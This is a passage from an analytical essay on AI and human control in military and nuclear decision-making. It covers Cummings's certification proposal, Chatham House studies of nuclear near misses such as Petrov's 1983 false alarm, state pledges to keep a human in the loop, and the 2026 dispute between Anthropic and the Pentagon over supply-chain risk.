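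The scales are an improvement because they separate a robot vacuum cleaner from a weapon that uses the same software. But Cummings still defines a deterministic system as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and puts computer vision near the non-deterministic end. Many vision systems use frozen networks, which by that definition belong at the deterministic end. She seems to mean that their behaviour is hard to predict.

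### Three roles for AI in the 2018 report

Chatham House reprinted the paper in *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (Cummings, Roff and colleagues, 2018) with a few changes, including an added mention of a pedestrian who died in Arizona that March after a self-driving Uber failed to detect her.

In the introduction, Jacob Parakilas and Hannah Bryce divide the uses of AI into analytical, predictive and operational roles. Analytical systems sort large amounts of data, for example from sensors that monitor an arms control treaty. Predictive systems forecast events, such as another government's next move in a negotiation. Operational systems, such as autonomous vehicles and weapons, act in the physical world. Parakilas and Bryce think it safe to assume that machines will not replace people at the top level of government. They expect AI to change what leaders know and how fast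 they have to decide.

They also expected the analytical role to have modest effects and thought the other two could be more disruptive. That ranking may suit diplomacy, but it fits nuclear warning less well. Software that sorts missile tracks is purely analytical, yet its errors could reach a president who has about eight minutes to decide.

Their treaty example has a similar limit. They suggest that a machine-learning system might raise many false positives at first, but that specialists could correct it and quickly improve its accuracy. This works when alarms are frequent and someone has time to investigate each one, but false warnings of a nuclear attack are rare and a warning crew has little time to investigate them.

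Parakilas and Bryce put most of their hope in "centaurs", teams in which a machine processes the data while a person spot-checks and corrects it. They warn that responsibility can get lost between person and machine unless designers test the connection with extreme care. They offer no evidence on how often a person under pressure would notice the machine's mistakes.

### Certification instead of control

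By 2019 Cummings had turned against the idea of meaningful human control. She called it "ill-defined" and "possibly a red herring", and argued that people often cannot exercise it. Her main example is from 1994, when American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots were in full control of their weapons, but they were short of time, and a controller who could have warned them did not know the helicopters were there.

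She contrasts this with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away. Faulty maps led planners to the wrong coordinates, and their review failed to catch the error. The pilot who released the bomb had little chance of noticing the mistake. She argues that for fixed targets like this, the most meaningful control comes when a senior official approves the target, often days or weeks before the attack.

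Cummings would therefore replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", with two layers. At the strategic layer, a person certifies that the target is legitimate under stated conditions. At the design layer, testers certify that the weapon can find and engage that kind of target better than a person could. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019, weapons that rely on machine learning to find moving targets fell far short of it. If one ever met the standard, she thinks militaries would be obliged to use it. She also wants manufacturers to lose their legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

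Cummings's argument seriously challenges the view that having a person approve each strike is enough. But she assumes that fixed targets involve little uncertainty, and her own example suggests otherwise, because the embassy was a fixed target and the maps were still wrong. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a similar case from the war in Iran, in which an American strike hit a school, allegedly because the data were out of date. An algorithm reportedly picked the target and the people overseeing it did not catch the mistake. A missile that never misses would make such an error worse, because it would be sure to hit the wrong target.

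Nuclear planning already has something like Cummings's strategic layer in the targeting and legal review that come before any crisis. That review certifies what a president may strike, but the hardest decision is whether to strike at all. If officials also certified in advance the conditions for striking, and a machine checked whether those conditions held, the result would be close to automatic launch, which Cummings does not propose.

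The design layer is even harder to apply. Testers can measure how well warning software detects test missiles and space launches, and how often it raises false alarms, but they cannot test whether it recognises a real nuclear attack better than people do, because nobody has ever launched nuclear-armed missiles at another country. They would have to rely on simulation, which Cummings considers inadequate.

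Her reason comes from self-driving car crashes in California in 2023, which she sorted by probable cause. In half of them another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, often, she believes, because the car had braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. A third of the crashes involved unexpected actions by others. Missed detections made up 10 per cent and planning mistakes 7 per cent. Developers had anticipated only these two smallest categories, and the other two emerged on real roads.

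The largest category is partly guesswork. A car that stops suddenly may have had a good reason, and human drivers are also hit from behind in around 30 per cent of their crashes. Shares of crashes also do not show how often crashes happen. Still, real use exposed failures that designers had not expected, which is a strong argument against certifying warning software mainly in simulation.

Cummings has become more worried about generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she calls for a moratorium on its use to "control, direct, guide or govern" any weapon until engineers can model and predict its hallucinations (confident errors). In 2026 she called a ban on all AI in weapons impractical, because the same technology runs household devices and helps to plan airliners' routes. The two positions are compatible, since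 the moratorium covers only generative AI. However, some of her 2026 evidence comes from tests of GPT-4, and her claim that generative AI cannot do mathematics reliably does not hold for newer models.

It is unclear whether her moratorium would cover nuclear decision support. A chatbot that ranks strike options for a president does not obviously control or guide a weapon, though its advice could greatly affect what happens next.

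### Who controls the supplier?

The other half of the 2017 paper is about money and talent. Cummings found that, worldwide, aerospace and defence companies spent only about 15 per cent as much on research and development from 2014 to 2016 as the information and communication sector. The car industry spent three times as much as defence. Skilled engineers moved to the industries that spent more. In 2015, for example, Uber hired 40 roboticists from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Cummings feared that militaries would field poorly tested systems because they no longer had the expertise to build good ones, and she wondered whether they would end up leasing critical AI services from Google, Amazon or Facebook.

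Her figures cover all research in each sector, not just AI, so they are only a rough measure. They also do not explain why military autonomy had stalled, which Cummings herself attributes partly to the armed forces' preference for aircraft with pilots. An hour of flight cost $68,362 in an F-22 fighter and $3,679 in a Predator drone, yet the US Air Force was considering building more F-22s.

Some of this has changed. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a Chatham House paper, describes a boom in defence technology and the rise of "patriotic tech", which blurs the line between civil and military work. Cummings had also predicted that the average American would probably get a driverless vehicle before soldiers did. By her own account in 2026, no company yet operates a truly self-driving car, because all of them rely on remote human operators. Meanwhile, Cole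 and Wilkinson report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. A military can use a weapon that fails Cummings's test, so the attack doesn't mean that machines had learned to judge targets well.

Her question about leasing was more prescient, though Anthropic, the company at the centre of the 2026 dispute, did not exist when she asked it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the US military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a kind of label "previously reserved for foreign adversaries", according to Chatham House's *AI and National Security* (2026), the announcement of a panel discussion.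 In August a court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

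Cummings worried that leasing would hurt military readiness, but she did not consider that a supplier might set conditions on how a military uses its product. Anthropic's conditions would have kept people in charge of some decisions to use force, but the Pentagon saw the company's influence as a threat to its own control. Both sides could say they were defending human control because they disagreed about which people should have it.

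Foreign customers also depend on the supplier's government. Startup Coalition, a British lobby group, reports in its post *Trump's Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs* that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and that the company withdrew the models from the market entirely. Cole and Wilkinson write that some policymakers in Westminster worry about a "kill switch" and fear deeper dependence on an ally they do not trust. A House of Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies for technology, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026).

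Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, an article in Chatham House's magazine The World Today, is more optimistic. He accepts that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology at a cost to sovereignty, but argues that Britain can develop its own capabilities without giving up either its autonomy or the alliance. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think that Britain cannot realistically build models to rival the American ones. They recommend running frontier models on local computers, so that a foreign government could not simply cut off access. (The British government rejected calls for another sort of "AI kill switch" in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. That one would have let Britain shut down AI systems at home.)

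Even with a local copy, a buyer would still need to know how the model fails and whether an update has changed its behaviour. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, by the British technology trade body techUK, argues that a buyer who cannot test for these failures has to rely on the vendor. Some of techUK's members could sell such testing, but the argument follows directly from Cummings's case for certification. If a state leased missile-warning software, its officers could have plenty of time, good training and the power to say no, and still not know that the vendor had changed which tracks appear on their screens.

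## Chatham House on human judgement in nuclear crises

Cummings wanted people to make the decisions that involve the most uncertainty. Other researchers at Chatham House had already begun studying how people made such decisions in past nuclear crises. They found that several alarms ended safely because someone doubted what they were told, but gave reasons not to count on that happening again.

### Thirteen close calls

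In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) collected 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they believe a state came close to using nuclear weapons. They drew on declassified documents, testimony and interviews, and excluded accidents with the weapons themselves. The table summarises the cases and includes one detail about Able Archer from a later Chatham House study.

| Date | Case | Danger | What helped to prevent nuclear use |
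|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1962 | Soviet submarine B-59 | The captain took practice depth charges for an attack | Another officer talked him out of firing a nuclear torpedo |
| Oct 1962 | US spy plane over Siberia | Soviet fighters chased it; US fighters with nuclear missiles went to meet it | The pilot realised his mistake and glided clear |
| Oct 1962 | British bombers | Crews sat ready for take-off | The prime minister kept preparations discreet |
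| Nov 1962 | Penkovsky warning | A spy's coded signal of a Soviet attack came after his arrest | A British intelligence officer judged it false |
| Oct 1973 | Arab–Israeli war | Israel's defence minister proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration | The prime minister refused |
| Nov 1979 | US exercise tape | Test data looked like a Soviet attack | Radar showed no missiles |
| June 1980 | US computer chip | A faulty chip led to reports of 2,200 missiles | Other warning systems showed none |
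| Sept 1983 | Serpukhov-15 | Soviet satellites reported five missiles | The duty officer reported a false alarm |
| Nov 1983 | Able Archer 83 | A NATO exercise resembled preparation for war | A US general advised against a higher alert |
| Aug 1991 | Soviet coup | Plotters took the president's nuclear briefcase | Commanders stayed cautious and the coup failed |
| Jan 1995 | Norwegian rocket | Russian radar crews took it for a missile | Russian leaders watched its path and waited |
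| May–June 1999 | Kargil crisis | Pakistan moved nuclear weapons out of storage | The US president mediated |
| 2001–02 | Kashmir standoff | India and Pakistan kept a million soldiers ready | Outside mediation |

*Too Close for Comfort* treats risk as probability multiplied by consequence. It does not calculate the probability of nuclear use, but argues that this probability is higher than most people had assumed, and that the consequences would be so severe that the risk is high regardless. Its best-known finding is that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. It calls the quality they showed "prudent judgement", which involves recognising what one does not know at the time, and distinguishes this from both trained judgement and gut feeling.

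The B-59 case shows how much can depend on one person, but also on the launch rules. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force the submarine to the surface near Cuba. Washington had told Moscow about the charges, but nobody had told the crew. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, thought that war might have started and wanted to fire. Vasili Arkhipov persuaded him to wait for orders. Arkhipov acted within protocol, which required three senior officers on B-59 to agree to a launch. On the other three submarines in the group, the captain and the political officer could agree on one between them.

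Dual phenomenology, the checking of one set of sensors against another, did more than human judgement to expose the two American false alarms. In June 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, heard by telephone that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. He kept his nerve, and was about a minute from telling President Carter when a third call informed him that no other warning system had detected them.

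People also created much of the danger. Savitsky wanted to fire, and Pakistani leaders badly misjudged how India would react to their incursion at Kargil. Only four of the thirteen cases began with a false alarm in a missile-warning system, the kind of case where better software could help most directly. Most of the others grew out of wars, political crises or misread intentions.

Lewis and colleagues recommend taking weapons off high alert to allow more time for decisions. They also want states to avoid large exercises during tense periods and to involve a wider group of people in nuclear decisions.

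### Bias, noise, perception and intuition

In *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022), Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues call nuclear policy a "wicked problem", a term Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973. People with a stake in a wicked problem disagree about what the problem is, so they disagree about what would solve it. No final test can settle the argument, and trial and error is too dangerous because every attempt has consequences. For example, involving more people in a launch decision adds checks but takes time, and states differ on whether checks or speed matter more.

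The authors conclude that nobody knows who is right about nuclear policy. That goes too far, because some disputes are about facts. For example, whatever their views on deterrence, researchers could measure how often officers in a simulator spot a false alarm.

The study is more useful on how individuals make mistakes. **Bias** pushes judgements in a consistent direction. People with confirmation bias read new evidence as support for what they already believe. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence ran Operation RYaN, a search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Officers in Britain, for instance, had to report whether the government was trying to buy more blood. Because Soviet leaders assumed an attack was likely, ordinary events could look like preparations for one. The study also describes conformity bias, the tendency in a hierarchy to follow superiors without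 question.

**Noise** is random variation between people who have the same information. If ten officers see the same alarm and four believe it while six do not, partly because some are at the end of a night shift, their disagreement is noise. It would be bias if all ten leaned towards believing the alarm because they had heard for years that an attack was coming. Unal and colleagues apply the idea of noise to the question of when an officer should alert superiors. They offer no measurements from nuclear crews, but they mention a way to get some, the "noise audit". In this setting, that would mean giving many officers the same case separately and comparing their answers.

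**Perception** covers the beliefs and experience through which people interpret an adversary. In 1976 the CIA had its own analysts and a panel of outside experts assess Soviet capabilities and intentions, and the two teams clashed over the results. Perception overlaps with bias, and Operation RYaN is an example of both.

**Intuition** is a judgement that people reach without being able to say exactly why. The Chatham House paper borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Like Cummings, it links good intuition to experience. Nobody has experience of nuclear attacks, though an engineer may well have experience of faulty computers.

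### Petrov's night at Serpukhov-15

Relations between the superpowers were very bad in September 1983. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced plans for missile defences in space. On 1 September, Soviet radar operators confused an off-course Korean airliner with an American spy plane, and a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. A warning of an American attack would have seemed more believable that month than in calmer years.

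Early on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering for a sick colleague as commander at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that a missile had left the United States, and then four more. Petrov had to check the warning and report to his headquarters. Headquarters would inform the General Staff, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliation. Estimates of the time available range from eight to fifteen minutes.

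Petrov checked the readings from other satellites in the same system, and they matched. This was weak confirmation without a second kind of sensor. Poor weather ruled out a visual check, and he had no radar data to support the alarm. The console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious, because the system was not supposed to be capable of that rating in those conditions. (In an interview that Lewis and colleagues quote, he remembered a rating of two, not three.)

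He also thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and come from more than one base. He knew that the satellites were unreliable and had spent weeks debugging the main computer. He later said that he also had "a funny feeling in my gut". He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a false alarm. Another 15 to 20 minutes passed before it was clear that he was right. The satellites' infrared sensors had picked up reflected sunlight.

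Unal and colleagues see both fast and slow thinking in Petrov's decision. They suggest at one point that he may not have been aware of the uncertainty, which fits badly with his own estimate of 50/50. They are more convincing on his background. He had trained as a scientist, and Bruce Blair, who knew him, believed that nobody had conditioned him to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final.

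Petrov's decision may have mattered less than the popular story suggests. The satellites reported several launches in quick succession, and the alert may have gone to the General Staff automatically before he had judged it. If so, he was advising people who already had the warning. Unal and colleagues also believe that Soviet policy required more evidence than a satellite alert before a launch, and Lewis and colleagues accept that someone more senior might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. The incident stayed secret until the 1990s and nobody kept a log, so the story rests mainly on Petrov's memories. He did at least refuse to endorse a false alarm when his superiors had reason to believe it.

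### Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Unlike earlier versions, it included new message formats, long radio silences and a move to an alternate war headquarters. Soviet officers feared that NATO might use an exercise to hide preparations for a real attack. The Soviet Union put air units in Eastern Europe on higher readiness.

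Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the activity and told his commander, General Billy Minter. Minter asked whether to raise the American alert. Perroots advised him to keep watching, and Minter agreed. Standard procedure would have required them to alert their superiors. An official American review in 1990 found that Perroots had acted "correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance".

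Perroots did not know the full scale of the Soviet alert, which the American warning system had failed to flag. He later wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given if he had known. Unal and colleagues conclude that people must supervise automated warning systems. But the case also suggests that Perroots showed restraint partly because he was badly informed. Software that combined the intelligence better might have given him a stronger reason to raise the alert level, unless it also helped him see that the Soviet forces were afraid.

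Historians dispute how dangerous the exercise was. Nate Jones argues that it almost triggered a nuclear war, while Simon Miles called it "The War Scare that Wasn't". General Andrian Danilevich, who worked on the Soviet General Staff at the time, said that nobody there believed an attack was imminent. Some of the Soviet movements may have been scheduled exercises, and many documents remain secret. Unal and colleagues set this debate aside as irrelevant to their analysis of how people decide. But it greatly affects what the case can prove, because if Soviet leaders never expected an attack, Perroots may have averted very little.

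The third case in the 2022 study came at a much calmer time. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine to the crew of a Russian radar station. Norway had sent Russia a letter about the launch a month before, but it apparently never reached the crew. The sensors worked properly, but the crew misinterpreted the readings because they lacked this information.

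According to Lewis and colleagues, aides brought President Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase within minutes. He and General Mikhail Kolesnikov followed the rocket's path by telephone until they could see that it would land outside Russia. In this account, the key point is that Yeltsin waited. Unal and colleagues found it unclear when Yeltsin became involved. Experts told them in confidence of another version, in which officials staged the briefcase's activation the next day to show that Russia's forces were ready. If that version is true, the case is evidence about lost letters and radar crews but not about how a president behaves under pressure.

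### What near misses can prove

The sample contains only crises that ended safely. If one had led to a large nuclear war, there might have been no study. The absence of nuclear war in these thirteen close calls therefore doesn't show that people are a reliable safeguard.

Even without that problem, thirteen is a small number of cases. If they were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in nuclear use, the probability that none would do so would be 0.9 to the power of thirteen, or about 25 per cent. With a one-in-five chance each time, it would still be about 5 per cent. Thirteen cases without nuclear use are therefore compatible with safeguards that fail fairly often.

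The selection of cases may also make people look worse than they are. False alarms may have been common in the Soviet system, and a crew that dismisses one in a minute is unlikely to become a case study. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be complete or may be only a small fraction of the cases. Aghlani, in an article that shares the report's title, *Too Close for Comfort*, thinks secrecy probably hides others.

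The number of cases also depends on how they are defined. Bennett's chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risk lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered it or might have done so. It also lists thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonations, which Lewis and colleagues mostly exclude.

Petrov's case also has limits as an argument against machines. It shows that a system that launched on a satellite warning alone could have started a war, but not that a person would do better than software that also required radar confirmation. His judgement might not have worked in another alarm, either. One of his best reasons for doubt was that five missiles were too few for a real attack. If the fault had produced 2,200 missiles, as in the American alarm of 1980, the same reasoning would have suggested that the attack was real.

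Unal and colleagues write that human judgement has often averted disaster but that it is uncertain whether this "will suffice to prevent all future catastrophes". They also say luck played a part, since Petrov was not supposed to be on duty that night.

### Training officers and reporting through several chains

The 2022 paper's recommendations mainly aim to make good judgement depend less on who is on shift. Duty officers should learn about bias and practise critical thinking for a crisis, as well as learning procedures and checklists. The paper compares this to surgeons mentally rehearsing an operation, including the ways it might go wrong. Lewis and colleagues had suggested training people to listen to their intuition. The more careful 2022 advice is to teach officers the difference between instinct and evidence. Petrov's experience suggests also teaching them how their own equipment tends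 to fail.

Unal and colleagues also want officers to be able to report through several chains of command, so that one superior cannot discard important information. In peacetime, feedback between levels would give officers practice in making counter-arguments. Extra channels could protect a dissenting analyst, but they could also pass on an alarm without the analyst's assessment. If the satellite alert did reach the Soviet General Staff automatically, it bypassed Petrov's assessment. A second channel is safer if it carries the officer's doubts along with the alarm.

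A further proposal is to set up risk reduction centres between nuclear and non-nuclear states to handle notices of missile tests and similar events. Russia and Norway had no such centre in 1995.

Training is hardest to provide to senior officials, for whom it may matter most. *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2023) draws on consultations with 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries. Some former officials recalled senior people who thought they needed no more training. They expected people at lower levels to be easier to train, and suggested attracting senior officials with time among their peers or access to the top decision-maker. Duty officers might therefore become better at judging a warning while the leader who receives it remains unprepared.

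Messmer and colleagues also recommend receiver operating characteristic curves, a standard way to study detection errors. For each possible alarm threshold, the curve plots the share of real attacks a system would detect against the share of harmless events it would report as attacks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Petrov faced the same trade-off and, by his own estimate, accepted an even chance of dismissing a real attack. Lewis and colleagues consider that prudent, but a military planner who feared losing missiles in their silos might not. Better training alone therefore cannot settle how sceptical an officer should be.

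### When someone wants the officer to be wrong

Petrov had to deal with a technical fault, while Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2018) covers deliberate interference. In the paper, Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis judge the likelihood of attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems to be "relatively high and increasing", and cite reports that the United States had infiltrated parts of North Korea's missile systems and caused tests to fail.

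Attackers might exploit human error, design flaws or a compromised supplier, according to Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons cyber attack risk relatively high says report*. They could then alter data, jam communications or feed in false signals (spoofing). Unal and Lewis thought successful spoofing could hijack the decision. According to Professional Security, they also warned that AI could add to complexity and cyber risk.

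Attempting an attack on nuclear weapons systems is much easier than succeeding. Unal (2018) writes in *Cyber Armageddon* that such an attack would take extraordinary capabilities that only a state could have, including virtual or physical access to closed networks. There is also little public evidence outside the United States.

Still, spoofing undermines the kind of reasoning that helped Petrov. An attacker who knew what officers expected could fake a large strike from many bases, or cause so many false alarms that officers dismissed a real one. Training officers to distrust their screens would make the second tactic easier. Unal argued that the mere suspicion of a cyberattack should make governments reconsider how leaders react in a crisis, as quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2018).

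### AI in early warning

Messmer thinks that AI in early warning could reduce the risk of nuclear war. It can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more data, which might give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. Her support is conditional because she sees two serious problems.

One problem is the shortage of training data. There have been few nuclear crises, and each depended heavily on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. A model trained on other kinds of crisis might miss or misread the signals. Peacetime data may not help much either, since forces move differently in a crisis. Messmer concludes that a nuclear crisis has all the elements of a scenario that AI cannot handle.

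Her argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A rocket engine gives off the same heat in a crisis as in a test, so software can learn to spot launches from peacetime data. Learning what an unusual troop movement means is much harder, because the few past examples come from different countries and decades. Petrov had never seen a real attack either, but he could draw on what he knew about American strategy and his own equipment. Unal and colleagues accept that programmers could build some of this knowledge into a warning system, such as the number of missiles to expect in a first strike, but doubt that they could foresee everything that might matter.

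Messmer also worries that a false positive may go unchallenged because operators may have too little time or information to question an opaque neural network. She points to lethal errors by the American Patriot missile system and Israel's Lavender targeting software, both of which had people involved.

Better software could make a rare false alarm harder to dismiss. Petrov doubted the satellites partly because he knew how often they failed. An officer whose system had been right for ten years would have less reason to question it and less practice doing so.

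## The case for a simple pledge to keep a human in the loop

Governments have mostly responded to the risks of AI in nuclear forces with a short promise that people will stay in control. In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the main nuclear states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". By July 2026 seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made similar statements, though they did not all promise the same thing. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

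### What the governments promised

The table sorts the main texts by the stage of a nuclear decision they cover. Officers and machines inform the decision by detecting missiles and setting out options, a leader or council takes it, and crews execute it. "Assumed" marks texts whose drafters assumed that a person would decide but made no promise about it.

| Text | Informing the decision | Taking it | Executing it |
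|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, 2022 | All "critical" actions | Assumed | All "critical" actions |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All "critical" actions | Assumed | All "critical" actions |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | All "critical" actions | Assumed | All "critical" actions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | No | Assumed | "Positive human actions" |
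| Pakistan's reply to the UN on military AI | No | Yes, "meaningful" control | No |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | Unclear | People bear "ultimate responsibility" | Weapons "under human control" |
| India's statement, February 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Russia's report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Unclear | The president decides | Unclear |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | A human "in the loop" | Assumed | A human "in the loop" |

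The pledge with the widest wording comes from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The same wording appears in the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in South Korea, which all three endorsed, as did Pakistan. Read literally, it covers the actions that inform and execute a decision but not the decision itself, presumably because the drafters saw no need to promise that a person would make it.

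President Biden and President Xi agreed on something much narrower when they met in Peru in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A state could honour that statement while software assessed the warning, drew up the options and, once the president had given the order, launched the missiles without crews, though neither leader proposed such a system.

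In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" or the checks that show an order is genuine. Congress did not promise to keep people involved in early warning, where it saw opportunities for AI. The section carries no penalty or funding ban. Su and colleagues note that a bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by forbidding the government to spend money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

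Nobody has defined "informing", and Su and colleagues found that states had not yet specified which actions are critical and must stay under human control. If turning a satellite's infrared readings into a missile track is a critical action, an analyst might have to check the readings before the software's track goes any further, and existing automation may already break the pledge. If only the final briefing is critical, an officer who reads the software's summary aloud to the president might be enough. The three governments could defend either interpretation.

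American wording has also become a little looser. In 2022 the Pentagon promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. In a May 2026 report, the Trump administration promised one "for informing and executing" them. The older version calls for a person at every critical action, while one person somewhere in the process could satisfy the newer one. The drafters may only have meant to shorten the sentence.

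Other governments used broader terms. Britain said in 2022 that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, spoke of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which could include raising the alert level as well as firing. China wants weapons under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". That could also cover a general who fired without orders, so the wording may have as much to do with Beijing's control over its officers as with machines. Pakistan supported a principle of "meaningful human control" that it said other states had already adopted, though no other text in the table contains the word "meaningful".

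Russia reported that the president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons and that human involvement and judgement are "decisive" in the nuclear field. The newsletter Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026) described this as encouraging and as the first known Russian commitment of its kind. Russia's report also mentions supervision by the country's top leaders, which one English translation renders as "strict oversight" and another as "strict control". Diplomats in the UN talks on autonomous weapons argued for days over differences in wording like this one.

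### Why a narrow promise might be the best one available

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the diplomatic case on the day Biden met Xi. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," he told reporters, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He described a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to a machine.

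China's behaviour that autumn lends this some support. One of the reporters pointed out that China had refused to sign the Blueprint from South Korea. Two months later Xi accepted the narrower sentence, and according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, China's official summary of the meeting echoed it. This isn't enough to conclude that the word "informing" had put China off, because the Blueprint covers military AI in general and China may have disliked other parts of it or the forum itself. Sullivan declined to explain the change and left it to reporters "to fill in the gaps".

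A short pledge may also survive a change of government more easily. Sullivan admitted he had no assurance that Donald Trump, who had just won the election, would keep to the agreement. Yet the Trump administration repeated the American promise in its own 2026 report, while it was pushing the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

That was easier because the promise requires the military to give up almost nothing. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, describes the promise as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation. Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. He was describing the analysis of large streams of data, which the promise does not forbid.

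An article in AI Frontiers makes this argument more fully. Armed forces want AI for fast conventional wars with many moving targets. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets. Nuclear planners mostly choose large targets long in advance, so they have much less use for such speed. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the military published those requests and would probably keep a project to automate nuclear decisions secret.

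The article's main argument is that leaders have political reasons to keep nuclear decisions for themselves. A decision to use nuclear weapons would be the most important of a leader's life, and leaders tend to trust their own judgement. Elected leaders would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war, and voters would punish anyone who suggested it. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI make the decision.

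This is persuasive about the order itself, but if no leader would ever hand over the decision, a pledge not to do so changes nothing.

Part of the answer is that some officials have given reasons for keeping a human in the loop that could stop applying. In December 2024 Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said it was "currently impractical" to replace a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, he explained that the AI technologies his force was introducing, even for routine tasks, were not yet "fully studied and worked out". A general who objects only because the technology is immature may change his mind when it improves. Russia's 2026 report instead described human involvement as a constant that technological progress would not alter.

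The promise may also matter to rivals, who can't see inside each other's command systems. A Chinese planner who feared that American missiles might launch automatically would have a reason to make China's forces ready to launch faster. A public statement from Washington gives that planner some reassurance, though not much while nobody can check it.

Sullivan's argument also depends on somebody building on the first step. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, complained 20 months later that the major nuclear states had held no sustained talks about how to put the principle into practice. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the human in the loop "necessary" but "clearly insufficient". Like many others, he also wants rules for warning and targeting software. Strategic Simplicity had expressed hope that Russia's new statement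 would help the NPT conference agree on something about AI, but the conference ended without a consensus outcome on any subject.

The pledge has so far been easy to make but hard to extend. It still has value, because a government that later wanted to automate the launch decision would have to break its word in public, and officials who opposed the change could cite the pledge in arguing against it.

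### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

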